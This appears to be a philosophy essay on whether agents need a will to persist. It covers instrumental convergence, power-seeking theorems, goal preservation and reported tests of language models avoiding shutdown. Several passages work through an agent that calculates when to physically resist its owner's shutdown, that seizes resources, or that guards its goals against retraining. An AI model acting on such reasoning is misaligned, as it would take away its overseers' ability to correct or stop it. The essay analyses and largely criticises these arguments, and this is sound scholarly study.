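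Philosophers have also defined categorical desires in ways that don't quite match. According to Timmerman (2015), in *Reconsidering Categorical Desire Views*, they don't depend on one's being alive, yet they give one a reason to live in order to satisfy them. *Morality and the Human Condition* (2020) describes them as desires we want satisfied whether or not we are alive to experience it, and its example is a suicidal person's wish to be dead. That wish gives nobody a reason to live. Whether a desire assumes that I will be alive is therefore a different question from whether I have to be alive for it to come true:

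| What I want | Does it assume I will be alive? | Must I be alive for it to come true? | Does it give me a reason to live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet room whenever I sleep | Yes | Yes | No |
| To finish my novel | No | Yes, until I finish | Yes |
| My daughter to do well | No | No | Only if I can help her |
| To be dead | No | No, I must be dead | No |

The last two desires are the most difficult for premise 2, because they can come true without me.

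### Wanting to live without a project

Critics say the line between conditional and categorical desires is unclear. Mitchell-Yellin counts the desire for a fine meal as conditional, while Pomona College lists enjoying a meal among the things people want to be alive for. Connie Rosati points out that either kind of desire can have the same object, such as finishing one's book. A desire can also change from one kind to the other. *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability* (Altshuler 2015) gives the example of someone who longs for a second date but, after enough dating, comes to see a date as just a way to fill a Saturday night.

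These examples suggest that we can't classify a desire by its object alone. We have to ask whether the person would give it any weight in deciding whether to live. Some cases will be borderline, but a father's wish for his daughter to do well after his death is not.

A more serious objection is that people want to live even when they have no projects. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, writes that "Williams has it backward" and that Williams's account fits only people who are seriously depressed. Most of us intend to go on living anyway, and we look for worthwhile projects because we would rather not be bored. We agree that a man had a reason to fight off an attacker without asking about his plans. Frankfurt thinks the desire to live isn't based on reasons at all. We love living, presumably because of natural selection, even when we don't enjoy it.

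Frankfurt treats self-preservation as one final end among several, even though he seems to describe what premise 2 needs, a will to persist that derives from nothing else and leads people to take up projects. He says people have other "similarly primitive" concerns, such as staying in touch with other people and being free from chronic suffering, and he doesn't derive these from the love of life. The fear of boredom doesn't explain every project either, since a man with an hour to live has little boredom to fear but may badly want to speak to his son.

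Frankfurt seems right about most people most of the time, and there are other reasons to think Williams went too far. Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, report David Benatar's objection that very young children have none of the categorical desires they will have as adults, yet surely have a reason to go on living. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, holds that life is good and that more of it is better than less. These objections show that someone can have a reason to live without having projects. But Premise 2 requires the converse, that nobody can have projects without a stake in living, and neither objection supports that.

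### A life jacket and a will

Suppose a boat is sinking and a mother puts the only life jacket on her son, expecting to drown. She wants him to survive more than she wants to live, so her goal can't be a means to her own survival. She may still love life as much as anyone, so she isn't an example of a person without a will to persist.

The evolutionary origin of parental love doesn't make spreading her genes the mother's aim, though a defender of premise 2 might point out that her genes will survive in her son. If she learned on the boat that the hospital had mixed up two babies and the boy wasn't related to her, she wouldn't ask for the jacket back. Frankfurt says that children are valuable to their parents because the parents love them, and that this love gives the parents reasons to act. In his view, the love isn't ordinarily a response to exceptional value that the parents see in their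 children.

The defender might say instead that the mother is preserving her identity. Enactive writers can say this because *Levels and Norm-Development* distinguishes four levels at which an agent makes sense of the world: the vital, the sensorimotor, the intercorporeal and the linguistic. She could be giving up her life at the vital level to remain the person she is in her relationship with her son. This is partly right. Frankfurt thinks there are choices people cannot bring themselves to make, and keeping the jacket may be one of them for her.

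But the identity she preserves will last only as long as she does, which may be a few minutes. If she has another child at home, keeping the jacket could have let her go on being a mother for decades. The defender can reply that she would no longer have been the same person if she had let her son drown. But then, as with the brother who plans a surprise party, preserving her identity just means acting on what she cares about most, and premise 2 is no longer about persisting. *Bringing the autistic lifeworld to supportive technology design* makes the enactive claim that experienced meaning ultimately traces back to what helps or threatens our autonomy. This claim leads to the same dilemma. Either the boy's danger matters to his mother because of what it does to her, which seems false, or her autonomy already includes his safety.

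A person who makes a will to provide for others has a goal for a time after their death, though making the will involves no sacrifice. Suppose a dying man leaves his savings to pay for his niece's training as a nurse. He doesn't expect to be alive when she starts, and the will takes effect only if he dies. He still chooses his means with care, going to a solicitor and finding two witnesses to sign.

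Not everyone who plans for a time after their death wants to live on in some form. Some do, such as a donor who pays for a library on condition that it carries the donor's name. But others give anonymously, and some want to leave less of themselves behind. Franz Kafka, for example, left notes asking his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts. So if the defender claims that everyone who makes such plans wishes to leave something of themselves behind, the claim has content but is false.

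The uncle went to all that trouble for his niece's sake, so he seems to want more than the peace of mind he will be alive to enjoy. If peace of mind were his only goal, a solicitor who falsely assured him that the will was valid would have given him everything he wanted, even though the niece would get nothing.

Kafka wanted Brod to burn his manuscripts, but Brod published them, and it isn't clear whether this was bad for Kafka. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death describes Parfit's view that satisfying desires we no longer have does not affect our well-being. Since the dead have only past desires, it seems to follow that nothing can harm us after we die. Others say that events after our death can harm us, but that the harm applies to the time when we were alive. Both sides can agree that Kafka had a goal while he was alive and that it failed after his death, whether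 or not the failure harmed him.

### Wanting only to die

A person whose only wish is to die has a goal that conflicts with persisting. Frankfurt replies that such people hate misery, not life, and would prefer to end the misery if they could. This is probably true of most people who want to die, and it is a good reason to help them with whatever is making them miserable. It also means that their wish to die doesn't show that they lack a will to persist.

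The reply may not cover every possible case. Suppose a very old woman is in no pain and isn't depressed, but feels her life is complete and hopes it will end soon. The defender may insist that she must love life deep down, or that she would want to live if something were different. But almost anyone would want to live under some circumstances, and that doesn't mean she wants to live now. If the defender won't accept anything she says or does as evidence that she has no wish to live, then premise 2 is no longer a claim about her wishes.

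An enactive writer could treat the wish to die as a disorder. *Enactive and simondonian reflections on mental disorders* describes mental disorders as disorders of sense-making, the process by which things come to matter to an organism. This may well be a good way to understand many suicidal people, but a disordered wish is still a wish, and someone can hold it for months and turn down invitations because of it.

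The defender can reply that everyone who wants to die still has the stake that comes with being alive, because their bodies go on repairing cuts and regulating their temperature. That is true, but getting what they want would be a failure by the body's standard. The stake might still be necessary for wanting anything, as oxygen is for human beings, but it doesn't determine what they want or what would count as success.

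### The honeybee's sting

When a worker honeybee stings a mammal, the barbs on her sting catch in the skin. As she pulls away, the sting tears out of her body, and she dies. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 how natural selection can favour behaviour like this. A gene for self-sacrifice can spread if

r × b > c

where c is the reproduction that the bee gives up, b is the extra reproduction that her relatives gain, and r measures how closely they are related to her. For two workers with the same mother and different fathers, r is 1/4. If a worker gave up one offspring, relatives as close as this would have to gain more than four to make up for it. But workers hardly ever reproduce, so c is close to zero, and even a small benefit to the colony can be enough.

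As with parental love, this explains how the behaviour evolved but not what, if anything, the bee is trying to do. A more interesting reply is that the colony maintains itself much as an organism does, since it stores food, controls the temperature of its nest and replaces members that die. Enactive writers could then say that the goal of defending the nest belongs to the colony, and that a stinging bee is more like a skin cell that the body sheds.

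*Cognition from Life* takes quite literally the idea that a system is cognitive if its behaviour sustains its existence. The paper distinguishes behaviour that sustains existence in the long run from behaviour that protects it in adversity. A bee that stings a bear would be protecting its colony in the second way, though the sting kills the bee.

This version of premise 2 still makes a substantive claim, because it implies that defending the nest could be a goal only if something maintained itself by that defense. It may even be right about bees, since it is doubtful that a single bee represents the safety of the nest as something to bring about. But if the bee has the goal as well as the colony, then an agent's goal can depend on what is at stake for something larger than the agent. A security robot might then get its goals from the household it protects, even if nothing the robot did affected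 its own survival. To avoid this conclusion, the defender has to say that the bee has no goals of her own when she stings. That is believable for a bee but not for the mother on the boat, who knows what she is doing and why.

### An agent that gives its own existence no weight

All of these examples involve living things, so a defender can always point to a body that maintains itself or once did. Suppose an engineer builds the original painting agent, which gives 100 points to a restored painting and none to its own existence, so it ranks two outcomes equally if they differ only in whether it still exists. This agent has a project but no appetites, since it never gets hungry or tired. Elina was presumably in the opposite position at the end of her life.

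"It wants things" doesn't simply mean "it is alive", because we can understand a description of a machine that wants things but isn't alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine, HAL 1.01, that has nearly all the psychological attributes of a person but would probably not be alive. Those attributes presumably include wanting things. An enactive writer can say that nobody could build such a machine, and the example doesn't prove otherwise.

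The agent probably doesn't value the painting as a person would. On Mitchell-Yellin's account, valuing something means being disposed to think it good, to respond to it emotionally, to see oneself as having reason to do so, and to protect or promote it. The agent promotes the restoration but has no feelings about it. If the painting stays damaged, that may not be bad for the agent in a way that should make us sorry for it. Giving the agent a wish to survive wouldn't remove these differences from a human conservator, because the wish wouldn't make it feel anything about the painting.

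Suppose the engineer now adds 10 points for the agent's own existence. The agent is then the painting agent that refused to make way for a better supervisor. The restoration is still worth 100 points, and the agent compares conservators as before. Yet if premise 2 is about preferences, restoring the painting becomes one of the agent's goals only with this change.

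## Whether an interest in power needs a will to persist

The painting agent doesn't value its existence for its own sake, but it has a reason to exist as long as the painting depends on it. Several writers on artificial intelligence generalize this point, arguing that almost anything with a goal has a reason to survive and gain power, whatever the goal is. If they are right, an agent can be interested in power without a will to persist.

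In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so by its own values it should try to stop them. Omohundro expected it also to copy itself to other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess." He thought the same would be true whatever the goal was, and whether the robot ran on neural networks or theorem provers. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says his nine-year-old nephew easily understood why the robot should protect itself, although some people at his lectures had stood up, red-faced, to object.

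Omohundro called such tendencies drives, which makes them sound like hunger. Bostrom points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns. They do it because not doing it leads to trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want. Bostrom's own term is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. His list includes survival, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He thinks an agent would often want to survive as a means to its goals, even if its designers gave survival no final value.

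In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin notes that moral philosophers had already used the same idea for less worrying purposes. On one reading of Kant, everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help each other, because everyone will need help with something. John Rawls argued that people choosing the rules of a society would want what he called primary goods, such as rights and income, whatever they planned to do with their lives.

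### The worth of staying switched on

A numerical example makes Stuart Russell's remark about fetching coffee more precise. Suppose an agent gives 1 point to coffee arriving by noon and no points to anything else, including its own survival. The coffee is 90% likely to arrive if the agent keeps running and 10% likely if it stops, since somebody else might fetch it. Running is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points more to the agent than stopping, entirely because it makes the coffee more likely to arrive.

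| Situation | Chance of success if it keeps running | Chance if it stops | Worth of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is likely to fetch the coffee | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| An equally good replacement is ready | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The coffee is already on the table | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent's goal is to be off at noon | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |

In the last row the agent has a different goal, and if it keeps running there is only a 10% chance that somebody will unplug it in time. The row with the replacement matters for software, which can often copy itself. Bostrom observes that an agent that can do this may have little reason to protect any particular copy, since another can pursue the same goal.

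These figures measure how much running helps the agent, but whether it will resist being switched off also depends on how likely resistance is to succeed. Suppose the owner reaches for the switch before the coffee has arrived, and the agent can try to block the owner's hand. If it succeeds, the chance of coffee stays at 0.9. If it fails, the owner storms out and there is no coffee. With a 50% chance of success, resisting gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, more than the 0.1 the agent gets by giving in, so it resists. With a 10% chance, resisting gives only 0.09, so the agent lets the owner switch it off, even though running would still raise the chance of coffee by 0.8.

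In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that people who predict that machines will seek power often miss the distinction between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather spend the time on other things. To predict what an agent will pursue, we have to know what it would have to give up and what else it could do.

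### From survival to power

Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent good." On this definition, any agent with an unfinished goal has some use for power. If a second coffee machine would raise the chance of coffee from 0.9 to 0.95, the machine is worth 0.05 points to the coffee agent. But a probability can't rise above 1, so no amount of money, influence or coffee machines could add more than 0.1 points to what the agent already has.

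That ceiling doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop at one spare machine. If a third would add 0.0001 and getting it wouldn't endanger the coffee, the agent will get it, since it has nothing else to do. The noon deadline may make it stop sooner. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Developing advanced technology first would only delay the milk. An agent that wants as many cups of coffee as possible, for ever, has neither a ceiling nor a deadline, so more machines will nearly always be useful to it.

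Gaining power often means taking things from others. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a universe. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it will move resources from there to somewhere it cares about whenever it gains by doing so. If it cares a little about the region, it will still move them whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than the loss there. For example, if the state of a public garden can make a difference of at most 5 points to an agent, and the garden's water would be worth 8 points to it elsewhere, the agent will take the water.

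Thorstad doesn't find this result surprising. He says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. But the result shows that partial indifference can have the opposite effect to total indifference. An agent that is indifferent only to other people, and wants something they have, may be more willing to take it.

Gallow warns that some claims about power are true only because of how people define it. If power means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, every agent with a goal would be better off with more of it. Birthday candles are worth having in the same sense if an agent can get them without giving anything up, but nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will use them.

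### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) put the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always acts to collect as much reward as possible. They asked what such an agent would do under most of the reward functions it could have.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then settle permanently in a café, a library or a garden. Its reward depends only on which of these four states it ends up in. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is the best choice in the other 18. If there were 99 places to settle instead of three, staying on would be best in 99% of the possible assignments.

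The theorem generalises this counting to all the ways of shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states. If the options on one side include a copy of the options on the other, at least as many shuffles favour the side with more options as favour the other. Shutdown is usually the less favoured side because it is a single state that leads to no others. The proof does not assume that the agent feels fear or loves life. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), attributes the tendency to symmetries in the agent's environment rather than to anything humanlike in the agent.

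Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from now on. The average is taken over all the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. Power in this sense is the ability to get what one wants, whatever that turns out to be, so a person in chains has little of it. If each final state in the example has a random reward between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 0.5, the average reward of a single final state. The on state, from which the agent can still choose among three final states, has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three such rewards.

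The theorem assumes that the agent has a reward function and acts perfectly on it. If every state has the same reward, shuffling the rewards changes nothing, so the theorem doesn't show that a totally indifferent agent would tend to stay on. It also isn't obvious how the result applies to trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis to goals learned in training, but that Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. Turner makes no claim in his thesis about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

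Thorstad argues that theorems like this one don't support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues proved that agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, but only conjectured that agents would gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He also objects that the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to think about the reasons not to.

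Shuffling rewards also leaves out the fact that people choose them. Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the true moral values of these acts, helping her is the best act only a quarter of the time, but that gives us no reason to expect a decent person to mug her.

His most original objection replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the world outside has three, the best of the 103 is in Dreamland in about 97% of shuffles. The reasoning that implied agents would avoid shutdown now implies that they will go off and count sheep. If we reject this conclusion because any sensible agent would see that one sheep-counting state is much like another, we concede that the number of states in a diagram is a poor guide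 to what an agent will do, including when shutdown is a single state. If we accept the conclusion, engineers have an easy way to keep agents harmless.

Thorstad is right that we can't predict how real agents will behave by counting reward functions. But his objections are about how common an interest in power would be and how far agents would take it. They don't affect the coffee calculation, which is about one particular goal rather than most goals.

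### Desires chosen at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, an instrumentally rational agent whose desires we don't know. He models her desires as a random sample from all possible desires. Roughly, our best guess about how much she wants an outcome is the same for every outcome, and learning how much she wants one doesn't help us predict how much she wants another.

On these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse, even if one of them would save her life. When she has three or more options, though, some can be more likely than others to be her favourite. An act with a certain outcome may be one she loves or hates, while a gamble over many outcomes usually averages out somewhere in the middle. So she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices later and, in many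 decisions, a bias towards keeping her desires. He finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources, which make up the rest of Bostrom's list.

Gallow uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival, even though an agent must survive to keep choosing. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose the game lasts at most ten rounds and she is equally likely to adopt any complete plan. One plan takes the safe option straight away. The other ten all begin with pulling the trigger, so she probably pulls it.

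His results differ from Turner's partly because Turner's agent gets rewards for the states it reaches, whereas Sia can also care about how she gets there. For instance, she may want to calculate the digits of pi without taking a break, and stopping to gather resources would frustrate that desire. If desires can be about whole histories, then for any act, some desire would make it the best one, as with the creature that wants exactly the twitches it makes.

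One reader of Gallow's draft objected that comparing plans in pairs is the wrong test. In the reader's example, an agent can make a million small changes to the world, or spend its first move on better technology and make each later change ten times larger. A random agent may be equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans, but the best plan overall could still begin with better technology for almost every set of desires. Gallow answered that there are two competing biases. More plans may begin with technology, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader replied that neither bias would apply if the world were fully predictable and the number of options stayed the same.

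The reader seems to be right that equal odds between pairs of plans don't settle how the best plans begin. How often they begin with technology or self-protection depends on what the agent's world is like and what its desires can be about. Gallow also assumes for the sake of argument that Sia has desires, though he notes that one may wonder why an intelligent machine would have any. His results, like Turner's, can't show that a reasoner without goals would want power.

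### Staying on rather than what?

Bostrom's argument relies on the claim that certain means promote almost any goal. Sharadin asks what it is to promote a goal. The obvious answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison.

Suppose an act promotes a goal only if it makes achieving the goal more likely than doing nothing would. Sharadin imagines a job applicant, Artie, who will get the job only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing surely promotes his goal, but it can't make the job more likely than doing nothing does. Suppose instead that we compare each act with not doing that act. In a second case, Artie is certain to get the job if he writes to either the head of department or the dean, and if he doesn't write to one he will write to the other. Writing to the head of department guarantees him the job,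 but by this test it doesn't promote his goal, because he would have got the job anyway.

Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. The coffee examples in the table already work this way. When nobody else will fetch the coffee, an agent helps it arrive by staying on rather than stopping, but not by staying on rather than handing over to an equally good replacement.

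This makes the argument about power much less alarming. Gathering extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but an agent will rarely have to choose between those two. We should expect trouble only if gathering extreme resources rather than moderate ones would promote most goals, and Sharadin thinks it wouldn't. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop right now, a million dollars would help him no more than one dollar. He also imagines a man called Brett who, whatever he wants, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, but we needn't avoid Brett unless we expect him to run out of other food. Sharadin also considers a rival account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely, and concludes that it doesn't support Bostrom's argument either.

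The gum example is good, but it depends on the words "right now." If Sharadin had all week and cared about nothing but the gum, a million dollars might help a little, in case the shop closed down and he had to pay someone to reopen it. He suggests that such reasons are probably very weak. But a weak reason can still decide what an agent does if the agent has no competing reasons, as with the very slight preference for a restored painting.

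### Goals with limits

When Quanta Magazine put Hinton's view of survival as a derived goal to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, she answered that people don't work this way. A person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start collecting all the world's resources or making sure nobody can stop them. She thinks the argument is based on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

People fetching coffee take sensible steps to get it, such as bringing a wallet, looking before they cross the road, and trying another café if the first is shut. They go no further because they also want to get back to work, stay out of prison and be on good terms with their neighbours. Mitchell's example is a good reason not to expect every intelligent system to pursue one goal regardless of everything else, but it doesn't show what an agent with only one goal would do.

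Mitchell borrows from the writer Ted Chiang the idea that the obsessive machine is really a picture of a big corporation, which increases shareholder value whatever the damage. A corporation has no fear of bankruptcy and no body to keep alive, yet it raises money and fights off rivals. It isn't a pure example of an agent without a will to persist, because the people who run it have lives and jobs to protect. Corporations can also have limited goals. Film producers, for example, sometimes set up a company to make a single film and close it when the work is done.

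Maarten Boudry argues in Human Progress that engineers should give AI systems time-limited, conditional goals. A system should do its task only while it is running, and always subject to further instructions. He also suggests setting the system's reward to zero if it ever resists shutdown.

A time limit works in the coffee case, because the agent has no use for running after noon. The condition needs more care. The designers have to decide how many points, s, the agent gets if somebody switches it off before noon. The agent then expects to gain 0.9 − s by staying on. If s is 0, it has a reason to avoid the switch. If s is 1, it does better by being off and may look for someone to press the switch. It is indifferent only when s is exactly 0.9, and the designers would have to adjust s every time the chance of coffee changed. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) mentions earlier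 proposals for building this kind of indifference into an agent's objective.

Boudry's rule against resistance is simpler. Resisting gives the agent 0 points, and giving in leaves a 10% chance that someone else will bring the coffee, so it gives in. It could still hide the switch early in the morning, before anyone wants to use it, unless the rule also counts that as resistance. Whether or not such rules would work in practice, they change the agent's goal by changing what it gets points for, and this changes its interest in survival. We would expect that if the interest comes from the goal and not from a separate will to persist.

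*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, raises a more basic objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the game its designers gave it to search. Guarding the plug isn't a move in chess, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider it. This is a good explanation of why ordinary chess programs don't protect themselves. They have no representation of the plug, so they never make the calculation that gave the coffee agent 0.8 points.

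But the post also accepts that a program whose search extended beyond chess could find the tactics Omohundro described. It says that if we teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, we shouldn't be surprised when the drone kills its opponent. The drone wouldn't need a will to live to do this, because it can consider and do things the chess program can't.

### Nietzsche on power and survival

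Omohundro and Bostrom treat both survival and power as means to other goals, but Friedrich Nietzsche thought that living things want power more fundamentally than they want to survive. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he warns physiologists against treating self-preservation as an organism's basic instinct. He says that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength, since "life itself is will to power," and that self-preservation is only a common by-product. He adds in *The Gay Science* that wanting merely to preserve oneself is a sign of distress, and that the instinct for power often leads creatures to risk or sacrifice their lives.

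If Nietzsche is right, the will to persist depends on an interest in power, not the other way around. A mountaineer who picks a dangerous route over a safe one fits his view well. If she only wanted to stand on the summit, she would take a helicopter, and if she only wanted to survive, she would stay at home. Nietzsche can explain her choice by saying that she wants to overcome something difficult.

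One such climber doesn't show that all living things are like her. Nietzsche's claim that every organism wants power is as sweeping as Spinoza's claim that everything strives to persist, and the same examples can usually fit both. Nietzsche also doesn't offer a purely rational agent any source of goals, because such an agent has no drives and so no will to power.

Some scholars read Nietzsche's will to power more modestly. Bernard Reginster takes it to be a desire to overcome resistance. Someone with this desire must also want other things, because an obstacle is always an obstacle to something. A cliff is in a mountaineer's way only if she wants to reach the summit. Maudemarie Clark takes the will to power to be a desire for the ability to satisfy one's other desires, which is close to what Turner and colleagues mean by power. On either reading, power depends on other ends, as it does for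 the coffee agent. But Nietzsche's climber also wants power for its own sake, so she would be disappointed to find an easy path to the summit.

### Language models that avoid shutdown

Recent tests have found that language models sometimes act to avoid their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such behaviour in 26.4% of cases across 15 models. Chin attributes this behaviour to the goals people give the models rather than to an inner will to continue existing. Chin may well be right, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish it, because a model with a terminal preference for existing would also avoid shutdown. So might a model imitating characters from the stories it was trained on, which is the explanation Boudry favours. Chin also reports a suggestion by Palisade Research, a testing organisation, that training on mathematics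 and coding problems may reward models for getting round obstacles. A model trained this way might treat shutdown as another obstacle, without working out what it would lose.

The reasons the models give don't settle the matter either, because a model's stated reason need not be what caused its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that models cited their own fate in 37% of the cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. When the consequences for the model were less severe, it cited its own fate less often but the task about as often as before, which suggests that the behaviour has more than one cause.

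## Whether a rational agent would mind losing its goals

An agent can lose a goal without being switched off, if engineers retrain it or it rewrites its own program. Omohundro and Bostrom expect a rational agent to guard against this, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps pursuing it.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains the reasoning with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The machine needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and because it hasn't changed yet, that standard is still how many paperclips each would lead to. As *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out, the old goal is likely to win that comparison.

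The machine won't always keep its goal, though. Suppose someone more powerful orders it to switch its goal from paperclips to ecosystems, and will make a million paperclips if it obeys but destroy its factory if it refuses. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine should give up its goal. It protects its goal only when doing so leads to more paperclips, and it never needs a wish to go on existing or to stay the same.

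### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, their term for instrumental rationality, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. An ends-rational agent could drop a goal it found wasn't worth having. But people who believe in instrumental convergence usually also think that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so they can't assume that it chooses its ends for good reasons. If every rational agent must keep its goals, then means-rationality must require it.

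One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. The argument that she has done nothing irrational goes roughly like this:

1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has.
2. On Monday night nobody is offering Ronya cake, so she isn't failing to eat any.
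3. On Tuesday she turns down cake, but eating it is no longer her goal.
4. So at no time does she fail to take a required means to a goal she has.

The argument partly resembles the wide-scope view of coherence, on which a ruler who won't murder a rival can become coherent by giving up the intention to stay in power.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it and is usually rational, but they deny that abandoning the goal is irrational. Much of Bostrom's prediction that agents will keep their goals still holds, because an agent that always does what best serves its present goal will keep that goal whenever keeping it helps. Gallow found a bias towards keeping one's desires even when those desires are sampled at random. But Bostrom's prediction was supposed to hold for any rational agent. If rationality permits an agent to drop its goals,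 then whether it keeps them depends on how it is built.

There may be other reasons for keeping a goal. Someone who believes that murder is wrong has a moral reason not to become someone who would commit it. If having consistent values makes a person's life go better, she has a self-interested reason to keep them. Neither reason can support a prediction about all rational agents, because the prediction isn't supposed to depend on there being moral truths, and some of those agents might have no well-being.

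### The delay objection

People often have to do what a goal requires long before they achieve it. If Ronya wants to bake a cake on Sunday, when the shops are shut, she has to buy eggs on Saturday. If she doesn't, she makes her mistake on Saturday, even though she only misses out on the cake on Sunday. It seems she also has to make sure in advance that she will still want the cake on Sunday.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They reply that if Ronya has no eggs on Sunday, she will want a cake she can't make, whereas if she has lost the goal, there will be no cake but she won't be failing at anything she is trying to do. They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that one will later lack the means to one's goal. They make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent will no longer have the goal by the time it goes unmet.

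Their critics answer with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint the wall and will never finish it. She knows this, but she paints until evening and doesn't press the button. According to the timing argument, she does nothing irrational on either day, because she works on the wall while she wants it blue and no longer wants it blue on the second day.

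The critics think she is irrational at the moment when she decides not to press the button. She still wants a blue wall then, and she knows she won't get one unless she presses. Someone is means-irrational when they fail to take a means they know to be necessary, and this can happen well before the goal fails. John Broome's man in the burning hotel is already irrational while he sits singing on the windowsill, before the flames reach him, and he would have been just as irrational if a sudden storm had put out the fire.

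This criticism seems right. On the first day Marian intends to paint the whole wall, believes that she will do so only if she intends to press the button, and doesn't intend to press it. She is therefore means-end incoherent, as philosophers usually define it, at a single time. She could have avoided this by giving up her goal that day. People often give up goals, and doing so needn't be irrational. On the simplest reading, Ronya does this on Monday night. The timing argument is therefore much more convincing about someone who changes her mind than about someone who keeps her goal and knowingly lets it lapse.

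The dying man who leaves his savings to pay for his niece's training raises a further problem. Suppose he still intends his niece to have the money and knows that the will is worthless without two witnesses, but he doesn't bother to find witnesses. He will be dead and have no goals by the time the will fails, so he will never fail at a goal he has at the time. He is surely as irrational as the man on the windowsill. Southan and colleagues can say that their exception doesn't cover him, because he lacks witnesses, not the goal. But their reason for the exception is that the agent no longer has the goal when it fails, and this is equally true of him. They need another reason for treating the loss of a goal as special.

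The timing argument would also count against the claim that an agent has reason to survive as a means to its goals. If somebody switches the coffee agent off at eleven, it has no goals at noon, when the coffee doesn't arrive. On that argument, it wouldn't fail at anything by letting itself be switched off. The example of the man with the unwitnessed will is a good reason to reject that conclusion too.

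### Present values and future values

Some critics frame the disagreement in terms of decision theory and ask which values an agent uses to score the future. Suppose a machine can paint 10 square metres of wall a day and gives 1 point to each square metre it paints. It has only Monday and Tuesday to work. On Monday evening, with 10 square metres painted and 100 still bare, it can rewrite its goal so that on Tuesday it gives 1 point to each square metre that stays bare. If it does, it will do nothing on Tuesday.

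Its choice depends on how it adds up the points. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe three kinds of agent, which they call realistic, hedonistic and ignorant:

| How the machine scores the two days | Points if it keeps its goal | Points if it switches | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic: by Monday's values, foreseeing how the switch will change its behaviour | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 | Keeps its goal |
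| Hedonistic: by whatever values it will have each day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 100 = 110 | Switches |
| Ignorant: by Monday's values, assuming it will paint on Tuesday whatever happens | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Either |

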